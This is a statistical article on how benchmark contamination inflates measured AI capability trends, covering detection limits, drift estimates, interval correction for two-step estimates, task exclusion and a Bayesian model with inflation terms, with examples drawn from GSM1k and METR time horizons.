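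A new test can still miss some contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds and concludes that a private test set deals with only one of them. A gap can also have causes other than contamination. Zhang and colleagues found that models with larger gaps tended to assign higher probability to the text of GSM8K, as expected if they had memorised it, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfit models, with a gap of 7.2 points, assigned it a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems or solution steps without using the test itself.

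### What a failure to detect contamination rules out

A search for contamination that finds nothing sets an upper limit on inflation only if it would probably have found a larger amount. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) work out how much in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* Suppose a detector gives each question a score, such as how predictable the model finds its text. Let $k$ be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones. With $m$ questions and a 5% rate of false alarms, the smallest share of seen questions that the detector will find 80% of the time is approximately

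$$f_{\min} \approx \frac{2.49}{k\sqrt{m}}$$

They estimated the separation by training a small model on reading-comprehension questions. It was about 1.0 when the model had seen the exact text, 0.7 for paraphrases and 0.44 for text with shuffled words. With 200 questions, the detection limits were 18%, 25% and 40% of the test, respectively. When the model had seen only the answers, the separation was indistinguishable from zero, so no number of questions would have been enough to detect contamination.

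The formula also underestimates how many questions are needed when samples are small. In nine settings where Shihab and colleagues used it to choose the number of questions, the detector found the contamination between 1% and 74% of the time instead of 80%, and it typically needed about 1.7 times as many questions.

An analyst also needs the gain per seen question to turn a detection limit into a limit on inflation. If 18% of a test could have been in the training data unnoticed, and each seen question gained the 25 points that Opoku and Banahene measured, inflation could be more than 4 points. This figure is rough because the two numbers come from different models and tests. Even this calculation is usually impossible for closed models, because outsiders can't estimate $k$ without comparable questions that the model is known to have seen and not seen.

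An audit can have little power to detect inflated scores. The full decision rule in *CleanScore* requires the gap between scores on the original and reworded questions to exceed both sampling error and the uncertainty about rewording. When Opoku and Banahene simulated a 10-point advantage for the original wording, the rule flagged it in 5% of audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC-Challenge. A clean result under that rule is therefore weak evidence against inflation of 10 points.

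Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for contamination in a way that needs no new questions. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition from February 2025, and MATH-500 is an older set of problems that came out before all the models in the study. Models released after the competition could have trained on its problems, and earlier ones could not. They therefore regressed the AIME score of each model on its MATH-500 score, both on the log-odds scale, with a separate term for models released after the competition:

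$$\text{logit}(\text{AIME}_m) = a + b\,\text{logit}(\text{MATH}_m) + c\,\text{After}_m + \varepsilon_m$$

In 90 models, the estimate of $c$ was positive, as contamination would make it, but not statistically significant ($p = 0.15$). The study concludes that modest contamination remains possible. If the p-value is two-sided, the 95% interval for $c$ includes shifts up to about 2.4 times the estimate. The comparison could also understate or overstate contamination. If newer models also had more inflation on MATH-500, some of the shift would cancel. If they had made real progress on competition problems in particular, $c$ would be positive without any contamination.

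### From gaps to drift

With gaps for several models, the analyst can estimate drift by fitting a line through the gaps against release date. With the same weights $w_m$ as for the growth rate, the slope and its standard error are

$$\hat d = \sum_m w_m G_m, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat d) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_m (t_m - \bar t)^2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of a single gap, if it is about the same for every model. A difference in difficulty that lowers every model's score equally cancels in the slope, so drift is in one respect easier to estimate than the level of inflation.

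The cancellation fails if the analyst works in percentage points and the models improve a lot. Suppose the new test is harder by the equivalent of 2 index points, on a benchmark whose logistic curve has a slope of 0.08 per index point. A model that scores 50% on the old test loses 4.0 points on the new one, and a model that scores 90% loses only 1.5. The gap shrinks as models improve, which looks like falling inflation even though there is no contamination. Converting both scores to index points before subtracting them avoids this.

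GSM1k offers enough data to try this on real models. The table lists seven closed models from the study with their release dates.

| Model | Release | GSM8K score | Gap (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 91.1% | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 88.7% | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemini Pro | December 2023 | 79.2% | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 80.2% | −2.2 | 1.6 |
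| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 89.8% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 93.1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 89.5% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The fitted line rises by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 1.1. Converted to index points, again with an assumed slope of 0.08, this is a drift of 1.9 points a year on this benchmark, with a standard error of 1.8 and a 95% interval from about −1.6 to 5.3. Nearly all of the fitted line's slope comes from GPT-4, because it is much older than the other models.

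That standard error is about three times the 0.6 percentage points a year that sampling error contributes to Epoch AI's growth rate. So even with a carefully built test of more than a thousand questions, the drift is much less certain than the growth rate it is supposed to correct. A longer series of nine models at three-month intervals, each with a gap known to within 1.2 percentage points, would reduce the standard error of the drift to about 0.6 percentage points a year.

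### Thin evidence on drift

Most studies of contamination measure its level in a handful of models at one point in time. The few that compare different times have conflicting results on whether it is rising or falling, and several measure models' exposure to the test instead of how much that exposure inflated their scores.

Some evidence suggests that inflation is rising. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites work from 2024 that found more contamination over time. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) searched the training data of seven open models for text from 13 benchmarks, then compared each model's score on a full benchmark with its score on the questions that had no match. Larger models gained more from contaminated questions than smaller ones, at least where there was still room to improve. If that holds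 generally, inflation would rise as models grow, even with the same amount of test material in the training data. However, the estimated gain depends heavily on what counts as a match, and strict rules miss questions that did help the model.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares two successive versions of one model. Some programming tasks have hidden tests that check rules the instructions never mention. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1. The change is striking, but it comes from a single developer and doesn't show how much the scores rose.

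The same paper shows how much contamination can vary between models of a similar age. When four base models (models before any fine-tuning) kept writing after they had answered a question, some reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the answers. Counting all leaked questions as wrong lowered the average score across 20 benchmark entries by 1.3 points for Tencent's Hy3-preview, 1.5 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 5.0 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and 16.6 for Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash. The models could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway and may have memorised others that they didn't reproduce, so these drops aren't direct estimates of inflation. But with such a spread, a trend line through a few models depends mostly on which developers' models are at its two ends.

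Other findings point to falling inflation. *BenchChecker* found that the effect of contamination on SWE-bench Verified shrank between 2023 and 2025. On bugs that take a person 15 to 60 minutes to fix, it fell from 55.8% to almost nothing. Models with higher scores also lost less when the contaminated bugs were removed. The strongest models had the smallest gaps in GSM1k as well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them, and point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. If they are right, inflation on any one test peaks and then declines as models master it. But a capability index regularly adds harder tests, so its inflation may not decline in the same way.

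Exposure to benchmark questions doesn't rise steadily over time. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched three large collections of web text for benchmark questions. ARC-Challenge had about 18 times as many contaminated questions in a collection that ends in 2022 as in one from 2020, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had about twice as many. For most benchmarks, a collection from January 2025 contained fewer of the questions than the 2022 collection, probably because it came from a single web crawl, while the 2022 collection drew on a decade of crawls. Developers' choice of training data may therefore matter more than its date.

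### Choosing a range

Limits on the level of inflation are useful because direct estimates of drift are so imprecise. If the analyst is confident that inflation always lies between zero and some maximum $M$, a straight-line change over $T$ years can't exceed $M/T$ a year in either direction. With a maximum of 3 index points and a two-year trend, drift lies between −1.5 and 1.5 points a year. Inflation that jumps halfway through can change the fitted slope by more, up to 2 points a year in a series of nine evenly spaced models. The limits tighten as the trend gets longer, so contamination is a smaller worry for a six-year trend than for one that covers only the latest year.

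The constructed example assumes a drift of 0.4 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.3. Converting this to success rates helps show whether it is reasonable. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a $\beta_m$ of about 0.6 on the natural-log scale, which is $0.6 \times \log 2$, or about 0.4, per doubling of the horizon. On tasks near a model's horizon, a drift of 0.4 doublings a year therefore increases the inflation in the success rate by about four percentage points each year ($0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.04$). At the upper end of the 95% range, 1.0 doublings a year, the extra inflation after two years would be about 20 percentage points. This is an extreme case, since it is close to the gain from deliberately training small models on the questions. At the lower end, −0.2 doublings a year, inflation would have fallen by about four percentage points in two years, which is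 easy to believe given the results for SWE-bench Verified.

The standard deviation of 0.3 is about what an analyst could achieve with nine models at three-month intervals and two matched tests of 140 tasks each, on which the models succeed about half the time. This figure includes only sampling error and assumes that the difference in difficulty between the tests is the same for every model. An analyst without such tests should use a wider distribution. The centre of 0.4 is a judgement, because the evidence doesn't show even whether the drift is positive or negative. A lower centre would be easier to defend for METR's own trend, since most of its tasks are private.

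## Subtracting or excluding contamination, and why the interval comes out too narrow

An analyst can correct for contamination by subtracting an estimate of drift from the growth rate, or by dropping suspect tasks and fitting the trend again. Either correction can bring the central estimate closer to the truth, but the usual interval is then too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the drift estimate or about which tasks to drop.

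### Subtracting an estimate of drift

In a plug-in correction, the analyst estimates each model's inflation, subtracts it from the measured capability, refits the line and reports the interval from the refit. If the estimated inflation follows a straight line over time, this is the same as subtracting the estimated drift from the growth rate.

In the constructed example, the measured rate is 3.0 doublings a year and the estimated drift is 0.4, so the corrected rate is 2.6. The standard error stays at 0.20, because subtracting a straight line from the points doesn't change their scatter around the fitted line. The refit therefore gives a 95% interval of 2.21 to 2.99 doublings a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.0 to 5.4 months, with a central estimate of 4.6.

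This interval is too narrow. The corrected rate has two sources of error, the sampling error of the trend (0.20) and the error of the drift estimate (0.3). If the two are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is $\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.36$. The interval extends only 0.39 on either side, or 1.09 standard deviations, so it contains the true growth rate about 72% of the time.

The coverage depends only on the ratio $r$ of the drift estimate's standard deviation to the standard error of the trend:

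$$\text{coverage} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Ratio $r$ | Actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 1.5 (the constructed example) | 72% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 46% |

Adding models to the trend makes the coverage worse. If the analyst quadruples the number of models and so halves the standard error to 0.10, the ratio rises to 3 and the coverage falls to 46%. The estimate is slightly more accurate, but the interval shrinks much more than the error does.

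In this example, subtracting is still better than making no correction. If the true drift is 0.4, the uncorrected interval, here 2.61 to 3.39, contains the true rate only 48% of the time. In general, subtracting an unbiased estimate of drift reduces the average squared error only if the estimate's standard error is smaller than the drift itself. The estimated drift for the seven closed models in GSM1k was 1.1 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 1.1, so there is no good reason to expect subtracting it to help.

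### An old problem with two-step estimates

Economists encountered the same problem decades ago. They often want to know how people respond to something nobody records, such as expected inflation, so they estimate it with one regression and use the estimates as data in a second. The econometrician Adrian Pagan analysed such "generated regressors" in 1984. Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, showed that the second regression's standard errors leave out the sampling error of the first, which biases the resulting tests even in large samples. They re-examined two published studies and found that correcting the standard errors had a major effect on the tests. Hoffman (1987), in *Two-Step Generalized Least Squares Estimators in Multi-equation*, complained that researchers still often treated the estimated values as ordinary data.

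In a contamination correction, the analyst subtracts estimated contamination from the dependent variable, capability, and refits the line. If the analyst estimates contamination separately for each model and the errors are independent, they add scatter around the line, and the ordinary least-squares standard error grows to include them. An error in the estimated drift of contamination over time changes the slope without adding scatter, so the standard error from the refit leaves it out.

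Weighting the models by their precision can make the interval too narrow even when their errors are independent. Lewis and Linzer (2005) studied regressions whose dependent variable is itself an estimate. They found that the most common approach, giving precise estimates more weight, usually makes the standard errors too small, because the usual weights account for sampling error but not for other reasons that points lie off the line. In many cases an unweighted fit with standard errors that allow for unequal noise did better.

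Two-step intervals are common in work on AI trends, with or without contamination. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, fits lines to METR's published time horizons and extends them to the dates when models reach a human workweek or workyear. Its ranges come from resampling the models 10,000 times with their horizons held fixed. The paper states that these ranges leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

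### Repairing the interval

The simplest repair is to add the variance of the first step. If the drift estimate is independent of the trend,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{corrected}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}(\hat g)^2 + \text{SE}(\hat d)^2}$$

In the constructed example, this gives a standard error of 0.36 and a 95% interval of 1.89 to 3.31 doublings a year. The doubling time is still 4.6 months, but its interval is now 3.6 to 6.3 months. Murphy and Topel's general formula also has terms for when both steps use the same data. Hole's *Calculating Murphy–Topel variance estimates in Stata* gives a short recipe for the calculation.

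Some analysts combine the ends of two separate intervals instead. This is safe but gives a wider interval than necessary, because it allows for both errors being at their worst in the same direction. Opoku and Banahene used this method throughout their audit of reworded questions, where they had to subtract the gap that rewording alone produces. They calculate that a single interval based on the summed variances would be about 38% narrower, but their sets of unpublished control questions were too small for that approach. In the constructed example, combining the ends of two 97.5% intervals would give 2.6 ± 1.12, while adding the variances gives 2.6 ± 0.71.

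Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out the same repair for another correction in AI evaluation. Developers often have a language model grade another model's answers, and the grader makes mistakes. Let $A$ be the share of all answers that the grader accepts, $H$ the share of correct answers that it accepts, and $F$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. The corrected accuracy is

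$$\theta = \frac{A - F}{H - F}$$

The analyst estimates $F$ and $H$ from a calibration set, which is a smaller batch of answers that people have graded too. With $n$ test answers, and $n_w$ wrong and $n_c$ correct answers in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(H-F)^2}\left[\frac{A(1-A)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{n_w} + \theta^2\,\frac{H(1-H)}{n_c}\right]$$

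Suppose the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers, 90% of correct ones, and 66% of 10,000 test answers. The corrected accuracy is 60%. Treating the grader's error rates as exact gives an interval of plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. If those rates were estimated from 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the full formula gives plus or minus 8.5 points. Unlimited test answers would reduce this only to 8.4, because the remaining error comes from the 200 answers used to estimate the grader's error rates.

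A second repair is to use a bootstrap that repeats both the drift estimate and the trend fit in each resample. METR's bootstrap already does this for the tasks in its trend, since each resample re-estimates the horizons before fitting the line. To include drift, the analyst would also resample the tasks of the re-created test in each round, recompute every gap, estimate the drift from these gaps, subtract it and refit. The middle 95% of the corrected slopes is the interval. This requires no formula and automatically accounts for scores used in both steps. But the bootstrap captures only sampling error. If the new test is harder by an amount that varies with the models' ability, every resample has the same bias.

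The third repair, multiple imputation, suits an analyst who has a distribution for the drift but no raw data behind it. The statistician Donald Rubin developed it for surveys with missing answers. The analyst draws a value for the drift from the distribution, subtracts it, refits the line, and repeats this $M$ times. Each refit gives a growth rate $\hat g_j$ and a variance $V_j$. Rubin's rules combine them:

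$$\bar g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \hat g_j, \qquad T = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j V_j + \left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_j (\hat g_j - \bar g)^2$$

The total variance $T$ is the average variance within the refits plus the variance between them, with a small addition because the number of draws $M$ is finite. In the constructed example, the average variance within the refits is 0.04 and the variance between them is about 0.09. With 20 draws, $T$ is about 0.135 and the standard error is 0.37, close to the 0.36 from adding the variances. With only 5 draws, the standard error is 0.38, and the interval has to be widened further because 5 draws give a poor estimate of the variance between refits. Refitting a line takes almost no computing time, so the analyst might as well use several hundred draws.

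In each round, the analyst has to draw one drift and apply it to the whole series. If each model's inflation is drawn separately, the draws partly cancel in the slope, and the interval is again too narrow even though each model's inflation has the right amount of uncertainty. For ten evenly spaced models over two years, separate draws with the same spread for each model reduce the drift's contribution to the standard error from 0.30 to 0.13.

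### Subtracting each model's own gap

When the analyst has scores from a re-created test, it is natural to subtract each model's gap between the two tests from its old score. But the gap is the old score minus the new one, so

$$Y_{\text{old}} - (Y_{\text{old}} - Y_{\text{new}}) = Y_{\text{new}}$$

Subtracting the gap between the old and new test scores from the old score gives the new score, so the new test's standard error applies. This matters most when the new test is small. If the old test has 1,319 questions and the new one has 200, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points on the old test and 3.5 on the new one. If an analyst subtracts the gap but keeps the old test's standard error, the nominal 95% interval covers the truth about 55% of the time.

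The same cancellation happens in the slope if the analyst fits a line through the gaps and subtracts the resulting drift from the old test's growth rate. Adding the variances would then overstate the error. Suppose all the error comes from sampling tasks, and the growth rate has a standard error of 0.20 on the old test and 0.22 on the new one. The drift estimated from the gaps has a standard error of 0.30, as in the constructed example. Subtracting it leaves the new test's rate, with a standard error of 0.22, but the formula for independent errors would give 0.36. That formula applies when the drift estimate comes from other models or another benchmark. The old test still adds information if it covers models that nobody ran on the new one.

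A difference between two tests can also have little to do with contamination. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), in a later version of METR's original paper, compares doubling times for 2024 models on two sets of tasks. The horizon doubled every 143 days on METR's own tasks and about every 70 days on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, or about 2.6 and 5.2 times a year. An analyst who attributed the whole difference to drift would subtract more than 2.5 doublings a year. Kwa and colleagues instead attribute it to the human times for SWE-bench Verified, which are estimates for engineers who already know the code and seem to be too short for the easiest bugs. Underestimating those times makes weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

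### Excluding suspect tasks

Exclusion requires no estimate of how much contamination inflated the scores. The analyst drops every task the models may have seen and computes the scores from the rest. This works if the dropped tasks are as hard as the others on average, and if exposure to them hasn't helped the models with the remaining tasks.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested several corrections on pairs of language models trained identically, except that one model's data also contained questions from five benchmarks, in up to 256 copies each. A correction should recover the score of the model trained without those questions. They drew test sets of 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated, and measured how far each correction was from that score.

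One method partly excludes suspect questions by giving a question less weight the more likely the model is to have memorised it. A combined method also predicts how the model would have answered the suspect questions if it had not seen them before. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Contaminated questions | No correction | Soft exclusion | Combined method |
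|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

When the easy questions had leaked, exclusion made the score much less accurate, because the model would have solved most of them anyway and the remaining test was harder. When the hard questions had leaked, exclusion removed less than a quarter of the error, because the remaining questions were too easy. At one copy per question, the inflation was so small that correcting it gained almost nothing, and a cruder exclusion rule from earlier work had an error of 7.4 points. One exclusion rule can therefore overcorrect some models and undercorrect others, which would add drift to the estimated growth rate.

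Wei and colleagues propose that developers add some test questions to their training data at known rates. Researchers need such known cases to convert a memorisation detector's scores into probabilities, and ten were enough for the simplest detectors. Only the developer can add these questions, and the experiments cover only exact copies of them.

Outsiders have to identify the suspect questions some other way, which can bias the result. *Excess Separability* considers an analyst who ranks questions by how familiar they seem to the model, then subtracts the model's accuracy on the least familiar quarter from its accuracy on the most familiar quarter. The difference can be positive without any contamination, because easy questions tend to be shorter and more formulaic and are more likely to recur online. The paper recommends matching the two groups on difficulty, as measured by models that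 predate the benchmark, and measuring accuracy only on questions that the analyst didn't use to fit the detector.

Contamination can also inflate scores on questions that never leaked. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained small models on half of 120 arithmetic questions and measured how much better the models did on the original wording than on rewordings. In one model family, training on the leaked questions raised this advantage by 2.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4). But within the contaminated models, the advantage was no larger on the leaked half than on the other half, so dropping the leaked questions would not have reduced the inflation. Wei and colleagues count such spillover as generalisation and see no need to correct for it. How much inflation an analyst should remove therefore depends partly on what the growth rate is meant to measure.

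Private tasks have a related weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published a description of each task in HCAST, the largest of the three collections in its task set. Developers could therefore train on similar tasks without seeing METR's, and they already have commercial reasons to train on cybersecurity and machine learning problems. In the original data, only 14 tasks were 1 to 4 hours long, the range that the leading models crossed in 2025, so one or two extra successes there noticeably lengthened a model's horizon.

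### METR's comparison of public and private tasks

METR made an exclusion of this kind in March 2026, when it recalculated its horizons without the 34 of its 228 tasks that have public instructions and solutions. These were 1 of the 66 very short tasks in a collection called SWAA, 28 of the 157 in HCAST, and all 5 in RE-Bench. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7, but most other models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%. The 80% horizons changed more, and fell for most recent models.

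If Opus 4.6 were the newest of ten evenly spaced models over two years, its drop of 0.74 doublings would lower the growth rate by about 0.18 doublings a year, which is almost as large as the standard error in the constructed example. Independent changes of 5 to 10% in all ten models would typically move the growth rate by only about 0.05 doublings a year.

METR doubts that contamination caused the drop, partly because the RE-Bench tasks are scored on how well the model improves a program or a training run, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such optimisation in general. On the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 had not mastered, the average success rate rose from 25% to over 95% with Opus 4.6. It also rose from 0% to 83% on a public HCAST task that involves finding a formula to fit some data. RE-Bench was already public when Anthropic trained Opus 4.5, so its presence online can't by itself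 explain the jump between the two models.

If METR is right, the private-only figure gives less weight to a kind of task at which Opus 4.6 excels, so it isn't a cleaner measurement of the same ability. The size of the drop also depends on the rest of the analysis. After METR made a rough adjustment for errors in the human task times, the horizons were 7 hours 38 minutes with the public tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes without them, a drop of 0.5 doublings. That would change the slope of the ten-model series by 0.13.

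Both unadjusted horizons lie well within METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the two estimates share 85% of their tasks. If every task were equally informative, chance would typically separate them by only about 0.4 of a standard error. But the RE-Bench tasks, which METR rates at 8 hours each, are close to Opus 4.6's horizon, where individual tasks affect the estimate most.

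### How much precision exclusion costs

Dropping 34 of 228 tasks widens an interval by only about 8%, if all tasks count equally. The interval probably widens more for the strongest models, because METR has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and the RE-Bench tasks are among them. When METR raised the number of these tasks from 14 to 31 in January 2026, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

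A stricter exclusion can change the trend substantially. abstractapplic (2025), a pseudonymous author who had written one of METR's tasks, tested this in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. METR had labelled each HCAST task by how much of it was available online, and abstractapplic kept only those labelled fully private. The extrapolated trend then reached one-month tasks in 2039, about a decade later than in METR's own extrapolation.

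Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper, replied with an estimate of how much precision this had cost. Only 32 of the 170 tasks were left. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so the errors grew by a factor of

$$\sqrt{170/32} = 2.3$$

The 32 tasks were also too hard for any model before GPT-4, which left about two of the original six years of data. The standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the length of the period, so cutting the period to a third tripled it. Together, the two changes made the standard error of the growth rate 6.9 times larger. That figure excludes the effect of having fewer models to fit, which would have raised it a little further.

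METR's original interval was 1.5 to 2.1 doublings a year. If it were 6.9 times as wide around the same centre, it would run from about −0.5 to 4, and the data could not establish that horizons were growing. Kwa's calculations gave a similar result. When he dropped both SWAA and RE-Bench, some bootstrap samples had a falling trend and his program stopped with an error. After he suppressed the errors and used the trend since 2024, the 80% interval for the date when horizons reach one month ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

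Most of the problem came from removing SWAA, which METR wrote itself and has not published. Megan Kinniment, who also co-wrote the paper, said METR created SWAA because a trend from HCAST alone was too noisy. An early version of that trend, based on models released within six months of each other, predicted a time horizon one year later of between 30 minutes and 2 years. When abstractapplic restored the SWAA tasks, the forecast moved from 2039 to mid-2030. Using the private tasks and SWAA, Kwa found a doubling time of roughly 8 months, with wide error bars, compared with 7 months in the paper.

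The labels also distinguish tasks with a public solution from tasks where only the problem is public. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's study to their labels and concluded that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks carried some risk of contamination. Kwa counted by task and found a similar share, with 59 of 91 tasks not fully private. Of these, 35 had a public solution and 22 had only a public problem. The 59 are about a third of all 170 tasks. METR's March comparison excluded a much smaller share, so it doesn't rule out inflation from tasks that were only partly public.

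An analyst can check in advance whether an exclusion is likely to pay. Suppose it removes a drift of $d$ and multiplies the standard error $s$ by $k$. It reduces the average squared error only if

$$|d| > s\sqrt{k^2 - 1}$$

With the constructed example's standard error of 0.20, an exclusion like METR's in March ($k = 1.08$) reduces overall error if it removes a drift of more than about 0.08 doublings a year. For the private-only analysis of 2025, $s$ was about 0.17 and $k$ was 6.9, so the drift would have had to exceed 1.2 doublings a year, when the measured growth rate was 1.7.

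## Putting inflation terms into a Bayesian model

An analyst can keep suspect tasks and treat their inflation as another unknown. A single Bayesian model then estimates capability, inflation and growth together, so uncertainty about inflation widens the interval on growth without a separate adjustment. But the analyst has to choose a prior for how inflation drifts over time, and the test scores often contain no information that could correct that prior.

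### The equations

Epoch AI's equation for the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ needs one extra term:

$$\mu_{m,b} = \text{logistic}\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b) + \lambda_{m,b}\big)$$

Here $\lambda_{m,b}$ is the inflation of that score in log-odds. Two more equations tie inflation to exposure and put the growth trend into the same fit:

$$\lambda_{m,b} = \alpha_b\, x_{m,b}\,\big(\kappa_b + d\,(t_m - \bar t) + u_m\big), \qquad C_m = c + g\,(t_m - \bar t) + v_m$$

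The exposure $x_{m,b}$ is 0 if the AI model cannot have seen the benchmark and 1 if its training data contained all of it. The bracket is the inflation at full exposure, in index points. It is the sum of the benchmark's typical inflation $\kappa_b$, the drift $d$, and the AI model's own deviation $u_m$. Multiplying the bracket by $\alpha_b$ converts it to log-odds. In the equation for capability, $c$ is capability at the average release date, $g$ is the true growth rate, and $v_m$ is the AI model's distance from the trend line.

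Fitting the trend line inside the Bayesian model, which Epoch AI doesn't do, carries the uncertainty about each AI model's capability into the growth rate. It also pulls the capability estimates of AI models with few scores towards the line, so a badly chosen trend shape would distort those estimates. Estimating the same growth rate as Epoch AI requires applying the trend equation only to AI models that led the index at release.

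### Choosing the priors and the clean benchmarks

Seeing the questions rarely makes an AI model worse at answering them, so a natural prior for inflation rules out negative values. A half-normal prior, the right half of a normal distribution centred on zero, does this. But with a scale of 3 index points its mean is 2.4, so if the scores are uninformative about inflation, the fit subtracts about 2.4 points from every fully exposed model. This doesn't affect the growth rate if the amount is the same for all of them.

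Ruling out negative drift is a much stronger assumption, because inflation can fall and still be positive. In the constructed example, it would remove the 9% of the prior that lies below zero. Mean growth would fall from 2.6 to 2.55 doublings a year, and the upper end of the interval from 3.31 to 3.14.

The analyst also has to decide how much information about inflation to share across benchmarks. If the model estimates each benchmark's inflation separately, most of the estimates will be very noisy. If it assumes the same inflation for all of them, one badly leaked test distorts the estimates for the rest. Partial pooling is a compromise in which the inflation levels $\kappa_b$ come from a common distribution, and the fit estimates its mean and spread. Epoch AI already does this for the slopes and noise levels of its benchmarks. Suppose inflation averages 2 index points with a standard deviation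 of 2 between benchmarks, and the scores on one benchmark give an estimate of 5 points with a standard error of 3. That estimate gets a weight of $4/(4+9)$, or 31%, so the pooled estimate is 2.9 points.

The drift also needs a common component. If each of ten equally weighted benchmarks had an independent drift with a standard deviation of 0.3, the drift of their average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. The fit would then understate the uncertainty in the growth rate, and this would not be visible in the output. Using a single $d$ for all benchmarks avoids the problem.

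The most important choice is which benchmarks count as clean, meaning that their exposure is zero. Candidates include private tests and tests published after an AI model's training data ends, so the same test can be clean for older models and exposed for newer ones. Scores on clean benchmarks rise at rate $g$ and scores on fully exposed ones at $g + d$, so the difference between the two rates estimates the drift $d$.

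An error in this classification biases the estimated growth rate. Suppose true growth is 12 index points a year and drift is 2, but half the content of the benchmarks classified as clean has leaked. Those benchmarks then rise by 13 points a year and the exposed ones by 14. The fit gives a growth rate of 13 and a drift of 1, so half the drift is counted as growth.

The comparison also assumes that both groups of benchmarks would show the same growth without contamination. This is doubtful, because clean benchmarks tend to be newer and may measure different skills. If AI companies have improved their models faster at programming than at other work, and most of the exposed benchmarks are about programming, the fit will count some of that real progress as drift.

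Finally, the drift needs a prior. Analysts who leave contamination out implicitly assume drift is exactly zero. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes a softer version of such assumptions, a normal prior centred on zero and narrow enough to make large violations unlikely. The constructed example instead centres the prior on 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Another option is a mixture that puts some probability on zero drift and spreads the rest over other values. With even odds between zero drift and the example's prior, estimated growth would be 2.8 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.35. If the prior on growth is flat, the scores can't change those odds, because both halves of the mixture fit them equally well.

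### Why the scores cannot separate drift from growth

Suppose every AI model has had full access to every benchmark. With $x_{m,b} = 1$ throughout, the expression inside the logistic function becomes

$$\alpha_b\big[\,c + (g+d)(t_m - \bar t) + (v_m + u_m) - (D_b - \kappa_b)\,\big]$$

The unknowns now appear only in pairs, so we can't tell a leaked benchmark from an easy one, a contaminated AI model from a capable one, or drift from growth using the scores alone. For example, adding 1 to $d$ and subtracting 1 from $g$ leaves every expected score unchanged.

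*What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) proved a similar result for the wording of test questions. If a benchmark's wording systematically helps or hurts an AI model, one can add any constant to the model's true accuracy, subtract it from the wording effect, and get the same distribution of scores. Models with logistic curves, like Epoch AI's, have the same problem. Jo and Wilson's remedy is to score each question in many natural rewordings, which works if wording effects average to zero. It would work less well for contamination, because most of the gain that Opoku and Banahene measured carried over to rewordings.

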